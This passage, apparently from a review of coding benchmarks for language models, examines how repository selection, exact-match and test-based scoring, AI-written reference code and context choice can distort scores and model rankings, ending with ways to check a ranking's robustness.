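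Issue-repair benchmarks can be even narrower. *UTBoost* (2025) points out that the original SWE-bench draws on only 12 popular Python repositories. *Merge-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine conflicting changes, uses 1,439 repositories. Using more repositories makes the score less dependent on any one project, but it doesn't correct for a filter that all of them had to pass.

Restricting targets to new files excludes most maintenance work, though programmers on established projects spend much of their time changing existing functions, fixing bugs and removing code. Long Code Arena never requires the model to predict whether an existing line should change. Bogomolov and colleagues also removed repeated lines and sampled fewer comments, imports and function headers than lines that use the project's own code, so the average score does not measure the share of suggestions a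 programmer would accept in a day's work.

The benchmarks that AI developers use to present their newest models also leave out much of a programmer's job. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine that appear in the reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, seven report the share of tasks passed, and only two state explicitly which ability they are meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues warn that passing implementation tasks doesn't establish that an agent can work out requirements, design a system, review code or maintain it. One of the eight, SWE-Atlas, covers some of these activities with questions about existing code, test writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

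Some builders now commission tasks instead of taking them from commits. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch for 91 repositories in five languages. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks by practising engineers, most of them new changes to recent public code, and its builders keep most of the set private. Commissioning removes the dependence on commit size and allows tasks that no project recorded. But the builder must decide what counts as typical work, whereas a commit at least shows that someone needed the change.

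### Right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right

Exact match rejects correct code that differs from the original. Suppose the original line in `fines.py` is `fine = DAILY_FINE * days_late(due)` and the model writes `fine = days_late(due) * DAILY_FINE`. Both lines calculate the same amount, but the model gets no credit. *Seed-Coder* (2025) acknowledges this problem but still reports exact match. ChrF would give partial credit to the reordered line, but also to a line with the wrong operator.

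Tests accept both versions of the line, but they check only the cases someone thought to include. A function that always returns 2.00 would pass `test_fines.py`, which checks only the ten-day fine. One that multiplies the rate by the number of days without checking for early returns would also pass, although it would charge −0.60 euros for a book returned three days early. SWE-bench also reruns tests that passed before the change, which can catch damage to existing features but not mistakes in untested ones.

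Tests can also be too strict. As in SWE-Bench Pro, some tests in the original SWE-bench required details missing from the task description, according to *Merge-Bench*. To create SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers reviewed tasks, and 500 of the original 2,294 remained.

Neither method measures whether the code is easy to maintain. FrontierCode, another of the benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined, adds a weighted score for things like test quality and whether a change follows the project's conventions. A language model judges the criteria that a program can't check, and Berndt and colleagues regard how well such scores reflect quality as an open question.

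### Newer code and the models' own habits

Code with a later commit date is less likely to be in a model's training data but more likely to have been written by a model. If its naming and layout are typical of one model's output, a similar model may reproduce it without having trained on it.

Estimates of how much public code comes from AI vary with the method. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million GitHub commits. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the functions contributed by US developers by December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. Horikawa and colleagues counted only commits that carried an agent's signature, which made up about 6% of commits in the established repositories they studied in 2025 and 2026. This figure is a lower bound, because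 developers can turn signatures off and the count leaves out OpenAI's Codex. It is a share of commits, so it can't be compared directly with a share of functions.

Classifiers that detect AI-written code can be badly wrong on individual projects. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), detectors flagged 82% of the go-github project's code from 2021, when few programmers had AI coding tools, as probably AI-written, compared with 70% of its code from 2025.

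There appears to be no published test of how AI-written reference code affects scores on a benchmark built from commits. The closest evidence concerns how predictable such code is. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected functions written by human programmers and had several language models write their own versions from descriptions of the functions. They then trained simple statistical models on code from one source to predict each token from the previous five, and measured perplexity on code from the same source or a different one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. For Python, a predictor trained on ChatGPT's code had a perplexity of 31 on DeepSeek-Coder's code and 38 on other code by ChatGPT. The predictors trained on AI output had perplexities of 88 to 89 on human code.

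This suggests that exact-match scores would rise if AI wrote more of the reference code. But predictors trained on human code also found AI code comparatively easy, so every model's score might rise without changing the ranking. It would be more harmful if models had an advantage on code written by a model from their own family. Claude Code made 83% of the signed agent commits that Horikawa and colleagues counted, so any such advantage might go mainly to Claude models.

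Two studies of model-written benchmarks give some idea of the size of this bias. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used DeepSeek models to write and check programming problems, and concluded that this might favour DeepSeek models, but only minimally. In *Silencer* (2025), some models did worse than expected on model-written benchmarks. Neither study covers exact match on real commits, where a shared style should matter more than when tests decide the score.

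Removing AI-written targets is difficult. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a code-review benchmark, excludes pull requests in which more than 30% of the comments come from AI. A benchmark builder can also drop commits with an agent's signature, but unsigned AI-written commits remain. When Horikawa and colleagues masked the signatures, their best detector had a precision of 0.332, so about two thirds of the commits it flagged had never carried one. Using only code from before 2021 would largely solve the problem, but current models may have trained on all of it.

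Even code that people type themselves may be changing. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in repositories linked to scientific papers, the share of Python function names in snake_case (lowercase words joined by underscores) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in late 2025. Language models favour this style, but some of the trends in the study began before language models were common, so the models may only have accelerated them.

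A direct test would compare signed agent commits with unsigned commits of similar size from the same projects and months. If Claude models gained more than other models on targets written by Claude Code, that would be evidence of a family advantage.

### Are comparisons between models still fair?

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that every model faces the same imperfect snapshot, so the ranking is fair even if the scores are too high or too low. This is correct when the errors affect all models about equally:

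measured lead of A over B = true lead + (error in A's score − error in B's score)

An error that changes two models' scores by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison between them. Some evidence supports this defence. In Weng and colleagues' study, outdated functions misled at least one of the two models on 16 tasks, and both models on 12 of those. Lin and colleagues deliberately overrepresented tasks of medium difficulty, and correcting for this didn't change the ranking of the four agents they tested. But a task that both models fail because of its context doesn't help distinguish them, so the comparison is based on fewer tasks.

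The competition run by JetBrains and Mistral AI shows that a change of context can also reverse a ranking. The organisers tested the same three models on the same 400 public Kotlin tasks with each team's choice of context. These are the chrF scores for one of the organisers' simple methods and two of the teams:

| Source of the context | Codestral | Mellum | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' recent-files method | 0.670 | 0.620 | 0.615 |
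| Team SaNDwich&TEST | 0.677 | 0.629 | 0.606 |
| Team WSPR_NCSU | 0.716 | 0.602 | 0.665 |

Codestral came first every time, by at least 4.8 points. Mellum was 2.3 points ahead of Qwen2.5-Coder with one team's context and 6.3 points behind with the other's, possibly because the models can read different amounts of text, so a long context might help one and be cut short for another. A fixed snapshot doesn't remove this problem, because the builder still has to choose which parts of it to show the models.

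The defence is therefore strongest for large leads between models that respond similarly to the context. It is weak for close results and for flaws that favour one model, such as reference code written by a model of the same family. A builder can test a ranking by recalculating it after excluding very large commits, signed agent commits, and targets whose functions changed in the same commit. If two models swap places, the benchmark doesn't support a claim that either is better.
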